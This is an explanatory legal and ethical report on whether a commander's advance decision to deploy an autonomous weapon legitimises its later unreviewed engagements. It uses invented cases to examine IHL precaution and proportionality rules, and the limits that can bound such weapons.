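# Can a commander's decision to deploy legitimise an autonomous weapon that acts without further human review?

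## What does a commander decide when deploying an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An engagement is one use of force against one target, such as a missile striking a radar. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly for defence. Warships, for example, carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, that militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC also sees these practices loosening as militaries take an interest in more kinds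 of target and in offensive weapons.

No human approves an autonomous weapon's individual strikes, but defenders of these weapons argue that a human has already exercised judgement. They say the deploying commander, who orders the weapon activated for a particular mission, knows how it behaves, limits where and when it may act, and accepts the remaining risk. This is advance approval, which authorises engagements before anyone knows their exact target, time and place. Governments disagree about whether it is enough. A News reported that at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave their experts two more years to work on rules and left open whether those rules would be binding.

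### What makes a weapon autonomous

The United States and the ICRC define autonomous weapons in almost the same words. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive.

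According to the ICRC, once an autonomous weapon is activated, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings fit a target profile. The profile is the set of readings that the weapon treats as a target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. So the commander chooses a target profile, and where and when the weapon searches for matches. Which object will match depends on what is there at the time.

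Neither definition depends on how advanced the weapon is. The American categories are based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. It adds that international forums have no agreed definition. The ICRC counts even landmines as crude autonomous weapons, because the victim sets them off without anyone else intervening, but the American directive does not cover mines. Both definitions include weapons that a human supervises and can stop, as long as they need no human input to select and strike a target.

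The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, picks the target and fires. Because a person still decides what to hit, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it looks identical to one and uses software to stay level or steer between waypoints.

Homing missiles are harder to separate from autonomous weapons. A pilot locks on to a particular tank and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. The Department of Defense calls this a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator selected the target. The ICRC likewise doesn't count a weapon as autonomous if all it does by itself is navigate or lock on to a target that someone has already chosen. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).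 If the pilot has already chosen the target, such a drone is closer to a homing missile than to an autonomous weapon.

Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The department still classifies them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only targets the operator selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on what the crew knew. If a crew fired the same missile into a valley hoping a tank would be there, the missile would select the target.

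The department also lets an operator select a group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hard case for this rule. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is doubtful that they are still attacking the group the commander selected, and the department's definitions do not settle the question.

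### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses another vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon does this and nobody can stop it. Ukrainian intelligence has reported that the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, selects and attacks targets with no operator involved, which would put it in the last category.

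These labels are useful, but they are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out. They also don't fully match the American definitions. The Congressional Research Service equates "autonomous" with "out of the loop", but the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator supervises. A supervisor who is "on the loop" may also have little power in practice, because some weapons strike too fast for anyone to intervene.

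Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a force runs a weapon at least as much as the weapon itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which would put a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends both on what it can do and on a decision to let it do so.

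American policy does not require a human in the loop, but the directive does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means that a person must consider the conditions in which the weapon will be used and choose to deploy it, after which the weapon may act on its own. On this reading, a weapon can act without a human in the loop and still be under human judgement, because the commander exercises that judgement when deciding to deploy it. This reading may soon matter more, because American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, foresees a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees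 Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### Case A: radars in open country

An invented case shows what the commander has decided at each point. The enemy keeps truck-mounted air-defence radars in a sector that friendly aircraft need to cross. The radars switch on for a few minutes and then drive away. The commander has a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It destroys itself in the strike, so it can strike only once. It will search a thinly populated area of 20 km by 20 km for two hours. Because the enemy jams radio signals, the commander plans on having no contact with it during the search. The Israeli Harpy, a real weapon of this kind, could find and destroy radars by itself from the early 1990s.

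The commander chooses whether to use a target profile that others prepared long before the mission. Engineers and intelligence staff record the pulses that one type of radar sends out, and program the munition to treat matching signals as a target. The commander should know which radar the profile describes and how the profile performed in tests, but cannot know for certain whether anything else in the sector, such as a decoy, will give off similar signals on the day.

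**Area and duration.** The commander marks out the 400 square kilometres and sets the two-hour limit. Reconnaissance from that morning shows a few farms and one road, but it cannot show who will use the road in the afternoon. Together with the target type and the single warhead, these settings bound the munition's behaviour. Nobody can predict the engagement itself, but the commander can rule out anything beyond the limits, as long as they hold. The American directive similarly requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator for further input.

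The commander exercises most of the judgement when giving the order, deciding whether destroying a radar somewhere in that sector is worth the danger to anyone who may be near it. The commander knows the purpose of the mission, the position of friendly troops and the latest intelligence, but may not know which radar the munition will hit. That radar might still be parked outside the sector when the commander gives the order.

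**Activation** is the moment after which the weapon may select and strike targets on its own. It can come later than the order, because the munition must first fly to the sector, and its seeker switches on only at the boundary. Until then, an operator can turn it back. The commander knows when the munition is due to cross the boundary and expects no further news from it after that time.

During the search, the munition circles and scans for signals. The commander knows how much time is left and roughly where the munition should be, but not what signals it is receiving. The intelligence behind the order also becomes outdated. Ninety minutes in, for example, a radar truck may have parked beside a farmhouse that stood alone in the morning's photographs.

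When a radar switches on and its pulses match the target profile, the munition dives at it. The commander did not choose that particular radar, or the time and place of the strike. If a family has stopped its van next to the truck carrying the radar, the munition will not detect them, because its seeker measures only radio pulses. According to the ICRC, users of autonomous weapons in general do not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what will trigger a strike, when and where it will happen, or whom it will affect.

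If no radar transmits within the two hours, the munition flies to empty ground and destroys itself. If it strikes, the commander may notice that a radar has gone silent, but that could also mean the crew switched it off in time to avoid a hit. Finding out what the munition hit, and who else was there, requires a separate effort, such as another reconnaissance flight.

### Case B: fighters on the edge of a town

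The second invented case follows the same steps on a smaller scale. An armed drone spends half an hour searching a one-square-kilometre strip on the edge of a town for enemy fighters. Families still live in the nearest streets. The drone's camera software treats anyone carrying a rifle as a match. It has four small missiles, so it can strike up to four times. Here too, the commander expects no contact with the weapon after activation, and nobody reviews a strike before it happens.

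Case B lasts a quarter as long as Case A and covers a four-hundredth of the area, but the commander knows less about whether a match will be a proper target. Lawyers call an air-defence radar a military objective by nature because it serves the enemy's war effort wherever it stands, and its status is unlikely to change in two hours. A person's status can change in seconds, for example when a fighter is wounded or surrenders. The ICRC observes that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one could look very similar to a sensor. Some people who carry rifles, such as farmers guarding livestock, were never fighters.

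### The legal principles, and three questions

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, binds both commanders. Three of its principles matter most for targeting.

- **Distinction:** a commander may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and so are fighters who have surrendered or whom wounds or sickness have put out of action.
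- **Proportionality:** a commander may not launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack:** a commander must do everything feasible to verify targets and to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

These rules all apply to an "attack", and lawyers dispute whether that word covers a whole deployment or each engagement. In Case A, distinction depends largely on whether the profile fits anything besides military radars, and proportionality depends on the farms and the road. In Case B, even distinction is difficult. The duty to cancel is a problem in both cases because neither commander expects to be able to reach the weapon.

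Whether the commander's decision legitimises what the weapon then does depends on three questions. Is the deployment lawful? Did the right people properly review both the weapon, when the armed force adopted it, and the commander's proposal to use it in this place? Is the deployment morally justified, given what a commander owes to the people the weapon may kill?

The answers can differ. Suppose the munition in Case A destroys a radar and hurts no civilians, but a technician had changed its software the week before and nobody had tested the new version. The strike harmed no one whom the law protects, but the review still failed. Or suppose the drone in Case B kills four fighters and no one else. A military lawyer might have no objection, while a critic could still hold that it is wrong to kill people whom no human has looked at.

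## Does the law require a human to review every engagement?

No treaty in force expressly requires a human to review each engagement of an autonomous weapon. The argument is over what older, more general rules imply. The most important ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and they apply to "attacks". If a commander's whole deployment is one attack, one careful decision may be enough, but if every engagement is a separate attack, the commander has to answer for each one before knowing what the weapon will hit.

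### The text of Articles 49 and 57

In Article 49, "attacks" means "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down a missile with a ship's gun is therefore an attack, just as bombing is. The definition does not specify how much violence makes up one attack, or when an attack starts and stops.

Article 57(2)(a) gives three duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack":

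- They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military, and are not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection.
- They must "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack", so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
- They must "refrain from deciding to launch any attack" that may be expected to cause disproportionate civilian harm.

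Later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons define "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time, and lawyers apply the same definition to precautions in attack. A commander may therefore skip a precaution if its military disadvantages are too great for the protection it would give.

Governments disagreed over the words "plan or decide" when they negotiated the protocol in the 1970s. According to Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the Swiss delegation feared the wording would burden junior officers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations nevertheless wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. So the duties fall on whoever makes the decision, whatever their rank.

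The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are among the states that have not joined the protocol. They are bound instead by customary international law, the rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, consider most of the protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities to be custom, and lawyers usually include Article 57 among them. However, the wording of the customary rules can differ. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out that the ICRC's study of customary law states the general duty of precaution without naming who must take the precautions. An argument that relies heavily on the words "those who plan or decide" is therefore weaker against the United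 States than against a party to the treaty.

### The permissive reading

The argument for advance approval is that the deployment as a whole is the attack, and the commander who orders it is the person who plans and decides upon it. On this view, because the treaty requires only what is feasible, a commander who decides reasonably at launch has done what Article 57 requires, even if nobody reviews the individual targets afterwards.

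The United States comes closest to treating the deployment as the attack. In a 2019 working paper quoted by Bruun and colleagues, it argued that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. It also argued that a commander may use an autonomous weapon against specific targets unknown to the commander at activation. Britain, France, Germany and several other states take a related view of military advantage, assessing it for the attack as a whole rather than for isolated parts.

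It is easier to show that the commander plans and decides. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, observe that no autonomous weapon is entirely free of human involvement, since someone has to program it and someone has to decide to use it in a particular battlespace. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, reads the phrase even more broadly, to include everyone from the officer who orders the weapon into battle up to the strategic command, as well as the people who develop and approve the weapon.

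Jensen supports this with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer approves a target, and an F-16 pilot flies to bomb it in weather too poor to see it well. The pilot gathers no intelligence about the target and does no legal analysis, but relies on the cell and the aircraft's computer. Air forces routinely strike this way. The example shows that the last person in the chain need not review the target again. But it supports autonomous weapons less than Jensen suggests, because the targeting cell examined that particular target, while nobody in Case A examines the particular radar.

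*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (Schmitt, 2013) responds to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on these weapons. Schmitt argues that the legal standard of care for both humans and machines is reasonableness, not perfection. The law also judges an attack by what the attacker could expect beforehand. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike causes fifteen, the attacker has not broken the rule of proportionality, as long as five deaths were not excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon after a sound assessment would be in the same position if the weapon then did unexpected harm.

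The commander still has substantial duties. Schmitt argues that a force may not use an autonomous weapon on its own if it could feasibly use other means to measurably improve target identification, such as sending a surveillance drone ahead to narrow down where the enemy is. He also argues that the commander must use a weapon under human control instead if it would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator.

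Neither Schmitt nor Jensen claims that the deployment is the attack. Schmitt writes that an operator breaks the rule of proportionality by launching a weapon into a situation where "the ensuing attacks" are likely to cause excessive harm. This wording suggests that the attacks come after the launch, and that there may be several. The conclusion that the law doesn't require a human to review every engagement can still hold, because one person can plan several attacks in a single order. But the commander then needs grounds for thinking that each attack will be lawful, which brings the argument close to the ICRC's.

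### The restrictive reading

The ICRC starts from the same definition in Article 49. Every strike by an autonomous weapon is an act of violence, so every strike must comply with the rules on attacks. In its position paper, reissued in March 2026, the ICRC therefore treats each instance in which the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack. Two missiles fired together at one truck would be one attack, but firing at the truck and then at a tank would be two.

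The ICRC also holds that each of these attacks begins at activation, even if the strike comes hours later. It reasons that humans must make the legal assessments and can only do so before activation, because no human takes part afterwards. It finds a precedent in the rules on landmines, where several duties that usually go with attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

Even the ICRC does not claim that existing law always requires a human to review each engagement as it happens. In its view, the law requires a much more demanding decision beforehand. Commanders must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for every relevant change they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and number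 of strikes. It also reads the duty to cancel or suspend attacks as a reason to supervise the weapons.

Its main argument against treating a broad deployment as one attack is that the rules require judgements about particular targets in particular circumstances. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A civilian lorry that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. If a commander declares every lorry of that type a target for the next two days, only some of them will be military objectives, and only some of the time. The problem is smaller for military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

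Proportionality also depends on circumstances. Schmitt himself writes that a tank firing on friendly troops is worth more than one far from the front, and that a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. He concludes that military advantage generally has to be judged case by case. The ICRC would agree, and asks how a commander can judge it for an object that nobody has yet identified, at an unknown place and time.

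Some governments and lawyers go further than the ICRC. A SIPRI study by Bruun and colleagues drew on submissions to the international talks on these weapons and a November 2022 workshop with 27 legal experts. It reports a view that human judgements must be made reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. It also reports that a number of states read the duty of precaution as requiring human involvement in real time. The United States and the United Kingdom reject this and accept judgements made further in advance, provided that the decision reflects human agency and humans remain accountable. The study found broad agreement that the law allows limited reliance on autonomous functions, but no agreement on where the limit is.

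### Can a machine make the legal judgement?

Jensen argues that the law would also let the weapon make the legal judgement, whereas in the readings so far a human makes it and the weapon acts on it. In his view, Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and weapons may one day do so as well as people, or better. He wants the law to demand the best possible application, rather than the best humanly possible. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can help to protect civilians but should not be "an end in itself". He also cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the usual standard for proportionality, the reasonable military commander, is a product of history and could be adapted to machines.

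Under Jensen's argument, a weapon that does the legal analysis must do all of it, and he accepts that no state may field such a weapon unless it can apply distinction and proportionality. The munition in Case A can apply neither, because it senses only radio pulses. The commander has to supply the legal judgement for a weapon like that, and Jensen's point about future machines does not apply to it.

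Schmitt describes an intermediate arrangement, in which humans set limits on civilian harm in advance and the weapon applies them. Armed forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian casualties, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt sees no reason why a weapon could not run similar calculations. Military advantage is harder to assess, and in 2013 he thought machines were unlikely to do it robustly in the near future. He therefore suggests that humans set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, such as a tank. This limit would have to be very conservative, and operators would need to adjust it as the campaign changed. The weapon might then raise the limit itself if it encountered a concentration of tanks, which is a greater threat than a single tank.

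He would treat doubt similarly. The law bars an attack when there is enough doubt about a person's status to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A weapon could calculate the likelihood that someone is a fighter, lowering it if its sensors detect a child and raising it if they detect a gun. It would hold fire when the likelihood was below a threshold that humans had set. Most or all of the experts at SIPRI's workshop accepted something like this as an extra safeguard, but not as a replacement for human evaluation.

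The ICRC objects that the legal categories are hard to translate into numbers. In its example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain is still legally protected from attack. A civilian who steals them to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and is a lawful target during the theft, even though the two thefts could look identical to a camera.

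Better machines could weaken this objection, since a system with more context might infer the thief's purpose as well as a soldier would. Bruun and colleagues found that one of the main divisions is between states that see the present limits as technical and states that think the law requires human judgement however good the technology becomes.

Two other arguments depend less on what machines can do. One is about accountability, and a participant in the SIPRI workshop summed it up as "the law does not bite on machines". The other comes from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes. He suggests that words like "excessive" may be vague on purpose, so that others can challenge a decision later and the commander has to defend it by explaining how the situation looked. Somebody would have to remove that vagueness before a machine could learn from precisely labelled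 examples.

These arguments do not rule out machine assistance. A commander can let software estimate blast damage, just as they can let a weather service forecast the wind. But the commander still uses the estimate to decide whether to launch, and so remains one of "those who plan or decide". A machine can take over some of the work behind the judgement, but nothing in the treaty suggests that the duty itself can pass to the machine. Under Jensen's own broad reading of the phrase, that duty stays with people at every level of command.

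### How large can one attack be?

The permissive reading is most convincing when the deployment is small. Suppose the commander in Case A launches a new group of munitions every few hours for a week, along an entire front, and calls the whole campaign one attack. The duty to verify "the objectives to be attacked" then requires only checking that the target profile describes a military radar. Each new attack requires a new legal assessment, but if the campaign is a single attack, the assessment from the first morning still applies on the seventh day, when the farms may be full of refugees.

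Adding strikes together can also hide harm. Suppose ten strikes destroy ten radars. Nine of them hurt nobody, but the commander could foresee that the tenth would kill twelve people in a roadside clinic. Twelve deaths might not seem excessive for destroying a region's air defences, but they might well seem excessive for destroying one radar that the other nine strikes had already made useless. If the commander may weigh only the total, no one has to consider whether destroying the tenth radar justified those deaths.

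The law sets some limits on this kind of addition. Article 51(5)(a) of the protocol forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate and distinct military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. Attackers must also direct each attack at a "specific military objective". The experts at SIPRI's workshop agreed that this phrase means something narrower than a goal or a mission. They disagreed about whether it can cover a class of objects, such as the tanks that a weapon is programmed to attack, or only one person or object.

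The ICRC accepts that a commander may sometimes assess the military advantage of several related strikes together, but only within a finite event with defined limits. Its example, which is close to Case A, is of loitering munitions that strike radars as part of a larger air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. The commander may value each radar for what its loss contributes to the whole operation. A commander who sent out the same munitions to destroy whatever they found would have to justify each strike by its own military advantage.

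None of these limits gives a maximum area or duration, but the purpose of the duty suggests one. Article 57 requires the commander to gather information and then decide, so an attack should cover no more area or time than the information can support. A morning's reconnaissance of a thinly populated sector is useful for judging an attack there that afternoon, but of very little use for judging one the following week. A commander who wants to continue until then needs to look again and make a new decision.

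The American suggestion that activation may not be an attack carries a different risk: a weapon could search for targets for hours while, legally, no attack was under way. Bruun and colleagues put the earliest arguable start of an attack at when the activated weapon begins to compare what it senses with the target profile, and the latest at when it applies force. The commander has duties before either point. Article 57(2)(a) covers people who plan attacks as well as those who decide upon them, and Article 57(1) requires constant care for civilians in all military operations.

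### What separate attacks would mean for defensive weapons

If every engagement is a separate attack, then every interception by a defensive weapon is one too. The American Phalanx gun can fire automatically at objects that approach a ship with the speed and altitude of a missile. The American Aegis and Patriot systems and Israel's Iron Dome can also engage incoming threats automatically while an operator watches. Against a salvo of missiles, such a weapon might carry out a dozen attacks in a minute.

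For decades, navies have relied on automatic guns that leave no time for a human to judge each engagement shortly before it happens. The operator who watches the screen cannot always supply that judgement, because some engagements are over before the operator can react. Other states have not treated these guns as unlawful, and lawyers consider how states apply a treaty when they interpret it. Either the use of these guns has been unlawful all along, or the law does not require a fresh human decision for each engagement.

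Under the ICRC's version, the commander can make the judgement at activation, which avoids the problem. The ICRC cites defensive weapons as examples of how armed forces already limit autonomy to comply with the law. On the open sea, almost anything that flies at a warship at the speed of a missile is a missile, which is a military objective by nature. There are also usually few civilians nearby. The commander does not know which missile will come, but has good reason to believe shooting it down will be lawful. If the ship is close to a busy air route, the commander must reconsider what else might match the target profile.

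Defensive weapons therefore don't show that the permissive reading is correct. Their long acceptance fits the view that the whole period of activation is one attack, but it fits equally well with the view that the period contains many attacks and the commander can vouch for them all. Schmitt and Thurnher note that the automatic guns serve only for defence and are fixed in place. These features limit the possible targets. A weapon that flies off to search for targets needs other limits on what it can attack.

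### Applying the readings to Cases A and B

In Case A the dispute over the unit of attack matters little. The munition has one warhead, so the deployment can include at most one engagement. Its target is a military objective by nature, so distinction is likely to be satisfied on either reading if the profile is reliable. The two readings can still lead to different conclusions about proportionality.

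Suppose the sector has four farmhouses with five people in each, and the warhead is deadly within 100 metres. Circles of that radius around the farmhouses cover about 0.13 square kilometres of the sector's 400. If a radar truck were equally likely to park anywhere, its chance of parking inside a circle would be about 1 in 3,200. Trucks keep to roads and hide beside buildings, so suppose the chance is 1 in 100 instead. Even if a strike there killed everyone in the house, the expected number of deaths would be 5 × 1/100, or 0.05 per mission. A commander who weighs the deployment as a whole would not find this excessive for destroying an air-defence radar.

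On the ICRC's reading, a strike on a radar beside a farmhouse also has to be lawful, because the commander can reasonably foresee it. The commander must therefore ask whether destroying one radar would justify killing a family of five. It might, if the radar threatened a large number of aircraft that afternoon. If not, the commander must change the limits on the weapon, even though such a strike is unlikely.

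This standard seems too strict if taken literally, because any artillery shell might land just as an ambulance drives past, and the law does not forbid artillery. The ICRC therefore limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable changes. Much then depends on how likely an event must be before a commander has to plan for it, and the treaty does not specify a probability.

In practice the two readings may lead to the same order. If the munition can store a map, the commander can bar strikes within 100 metres of a farmhouse, which would exclude less than a thousandth of the search area. A precaution that excludes so little is feasible, so Article 57 would require it even on the permissive reading. It would also require a surveillance flight shortly before launch, if an aircraft is available and the risk to it is acceptable. With those precautions, a commander could lawfully launch the munition without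 anyone reviewing the engagement.

Case B is much harder to defend, even for someone who regards the half-hour deployment as one attack. The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are fighters, but has only a profile that matches anyone with a rifle. Schmitt counts carrying a weapon as evidence that someone is a fighter, but he also insists that attackers need more certainty in calmer places than on a "hot" battlefield. In a strip where families live nearby and farmers carry guns, a reasonable attacker would hesitate. Schmitt's rule on the choice of weapon would probably also require the commander to use an alternative if one were available, such as soldiers watching the strip from cover or a drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam.

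A commander could strengthen the case with good intelligence that the civilians had left and only fighters remained. But the drone would still be unable to recognise a fighter who was surrendering or badly wounded. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Case B shows why, because nobody judges a person's status at the moment of attack. The commander cannot do so before launch, and the camera software only checks for a rifle.

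The unit of attack also matters here because the drone can strike four times and the first strike changes the scene. Suppose it kills two fighters and wounds a third. Neighbours run out to help, and one picks up a rifle to move it away from the wounded man. The software registers a match. If the whole deployment is one attack, the pre-launch assessment must also cover the second missile, and the commander may have considered only the total expected harm. If each engagement is a separate attack, the commander had to consider at activation who might be there after the first explosion, and could have limited the drone to a single strike.

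## When is a weapon's behaviour known and bounded well enough to authorise its use?

A commander who approves engagements in advance relies on evidence about how the weapon behaves and on limits to the harm it can do. The weapon's behaviour is *known* if the evidence is good, for example if testers have shown it many harmless objects and recorded what it did. The behaviour is *bounded* if the limits hold, so that the weapon cannot strike outside a set area, after a set time, or more than a set number of times.

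A weapon's behaviour can be well known but poorly bounded, or the reverse. A landmine is known to explode when something heavy enough presses on it, but it may stay active for decades, and anyone may step on it. If a prototype missile with untested recognition software searches an empty stretch of ocean for ten minutes, its behaviour is well bounded because no ferry is within reach, even though nobody can say what it would do near one.

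The better the evidence of how a weapon will behave, the looser the limits on its use can be. But the commander always needs some of both, because limits only work if the weapon keeps to them. If the munition in Case A uses satellite navigation to stay in its sector and the enemy jams the signals, the commander needs to know whether it will turn back, hold its course by other instruments, or stray.

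The ICRC holds that users must understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile, the ways it can fail and how it reacts to enemy deception. It compares this to laser-guided bombs, whose users must know whether smoke will block the laser. In its view, activating a weapon without knowing what besides its intended targets could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. It is especially wary of weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, because the software may have changed since it was tested.

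### The limits a commander can set

Armed forces already limit their troops' actions with rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how to use force. These rules can also restrict an autonomous weapon's targets, range, time on station and use of munitions, as Cherry and Johnson, who were both military professors of law at the US Naval War College, point out in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

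The area determines what the weapon can encounter. A smaller area usually contains fewer civilians and fewer objects that resemble the target, and reconnaissance can cover it more thoroughly. The commander also has to allow for navigation errors. If the munition in Case A could be 1 km off course in any direction, the commander must check a square of 22 km by 22 km, an area about a fifth larger than the one marked on the map.

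A shorter duration also means that the weapon encounters fewer things and the intelligence has less time to become outdated. Cherry and Johnson note that an estimate of civilian harm applies to one situation, and that staff must redo it when conditions change. They also mention energy supply as a limit. A munition with fuel for two hours cannot strike in the third hour, whatever its software does, so this limit is more dependable than a software timer.

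How well a target type limits what a weapon will strike depends mainly on what else looks the same to its sensor. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine, but a weapon that targets utility trucks carrying soldiers may well strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

A cap on the number of strikes limits the total harm, but it doesn't make any single strike more accurate. If a third of a weapon's matches are wrong, a third of its strikes will be wrong on average, whether it carries one missile or four. The cap also applies to each weapon separately, so a commander who launches 20 single-warhead munitions has authorised up to 20 strikes.

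An abort link is a radio connection through which an operator can cancel the mission. It helps only if the signal gets through, the operator knows of a reason to cancel, and there is time to act. Jamming often cuts such links in Ukraine, according to *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. An expert interviewed for the report warned that a drone flying 200 km alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

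Engineers can reverse the default, so that the weapon breaks off whenever it stops receiving permission to continue. This is safer for civilians, but it lets the enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. In Case A, where the enemy jams radio signals, a munition built this way would probably never complete a search.

Self-deactivation matters most when the user has no communications link to the weapon. The weapon destroys or disables itself when the mission ends, so that it cannot harm anyone afterwards. A 1907 treaty already required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC wants a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, with a backup, on any autonomous weapon that its user cannot monitor and switch off. Even a good mechanism sometimes fails. If 2% fail and a commander launches 50 munitions that find no target, on average one live warhead will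 be left on the ground.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews already work under advance approval that their commander can loosen or tighten. In a 2026 opinion column for The Blaze, Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, an American think tank, proposes applying the same orders to autonomous weapons. There are three of them, which the military calls weapons control statuses:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
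- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

The commander chooses a status according to the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and may set different statuses for different units at the same time. A crew under "weapons tight" does not ask permission for each shot, because the commander has already made the main judgement by setting the status. Thibeau argues that autonomous weapons could work the same way. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, with little civilian shipping, a weapon hunting warships could be set to tight or free. In central Tehran, an autonomous weapon would be on hold, and a human would have to authorise each engagement.

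The proposal has the advantage that officers already understand the orders. But "positively identified" means something different for a machine. A human crew can identify an aircraft by combining its radar track, flight plan, transponder signal and answer to a radio call. The munition in Case A identifies a target only by matching some pulses to the profile, so "weapons tight" restricts it only to the extent that the profile is reliable.

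"Weapons free" is riskier still on land. Most civilian objects are neither hostile nor friendly, so a weapon under this status could strike a bus because nothing marked it as friendly. A commander could justify that status only where almost everything the weapon might encounter is a lawful target. Thibeau accepts this and would reserve the most permissive statuses for places where telling targets apart is simple.

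"Weapons hold" needs a working communications link. If the munition in Case A had to wait for an order before striking a radar, it could not attack while the enemy was jamming that link. The three statuses also do not specify an area, time limit or maximum number of strikes, so the commander has to set these separately.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a much more detailed form of advance approval. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive to say which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. An advance *control* directive would similarly record what an autonomous system may do while no human can intervene. Devitt argues that a justified weapon should have such a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

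The commander and a team of experts prepare it well before the mission. Simplified, the process runs as follows:

1. The team collects what it knows about its own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather. This gives the weapon a baseline to compare with what it senses later.
2. It builds a simulation of the battlefield with the weapon in it.
3. The commander works through scenarios in the simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They slow fast events down and speed slow ones up, so that people can follow them.
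4. They compare ways of achieving the objective, decide what the weapon should do in each scenario, and record the conditions that trigger each action.
5. They write the orders and check that the system interprets them correctly. If the simulated weapon does something they did not intend, they change its settings and try again.
6. The commander signs the directive. During the mission, the weapon acts within it, keeps a record, and reports when contact resumes.

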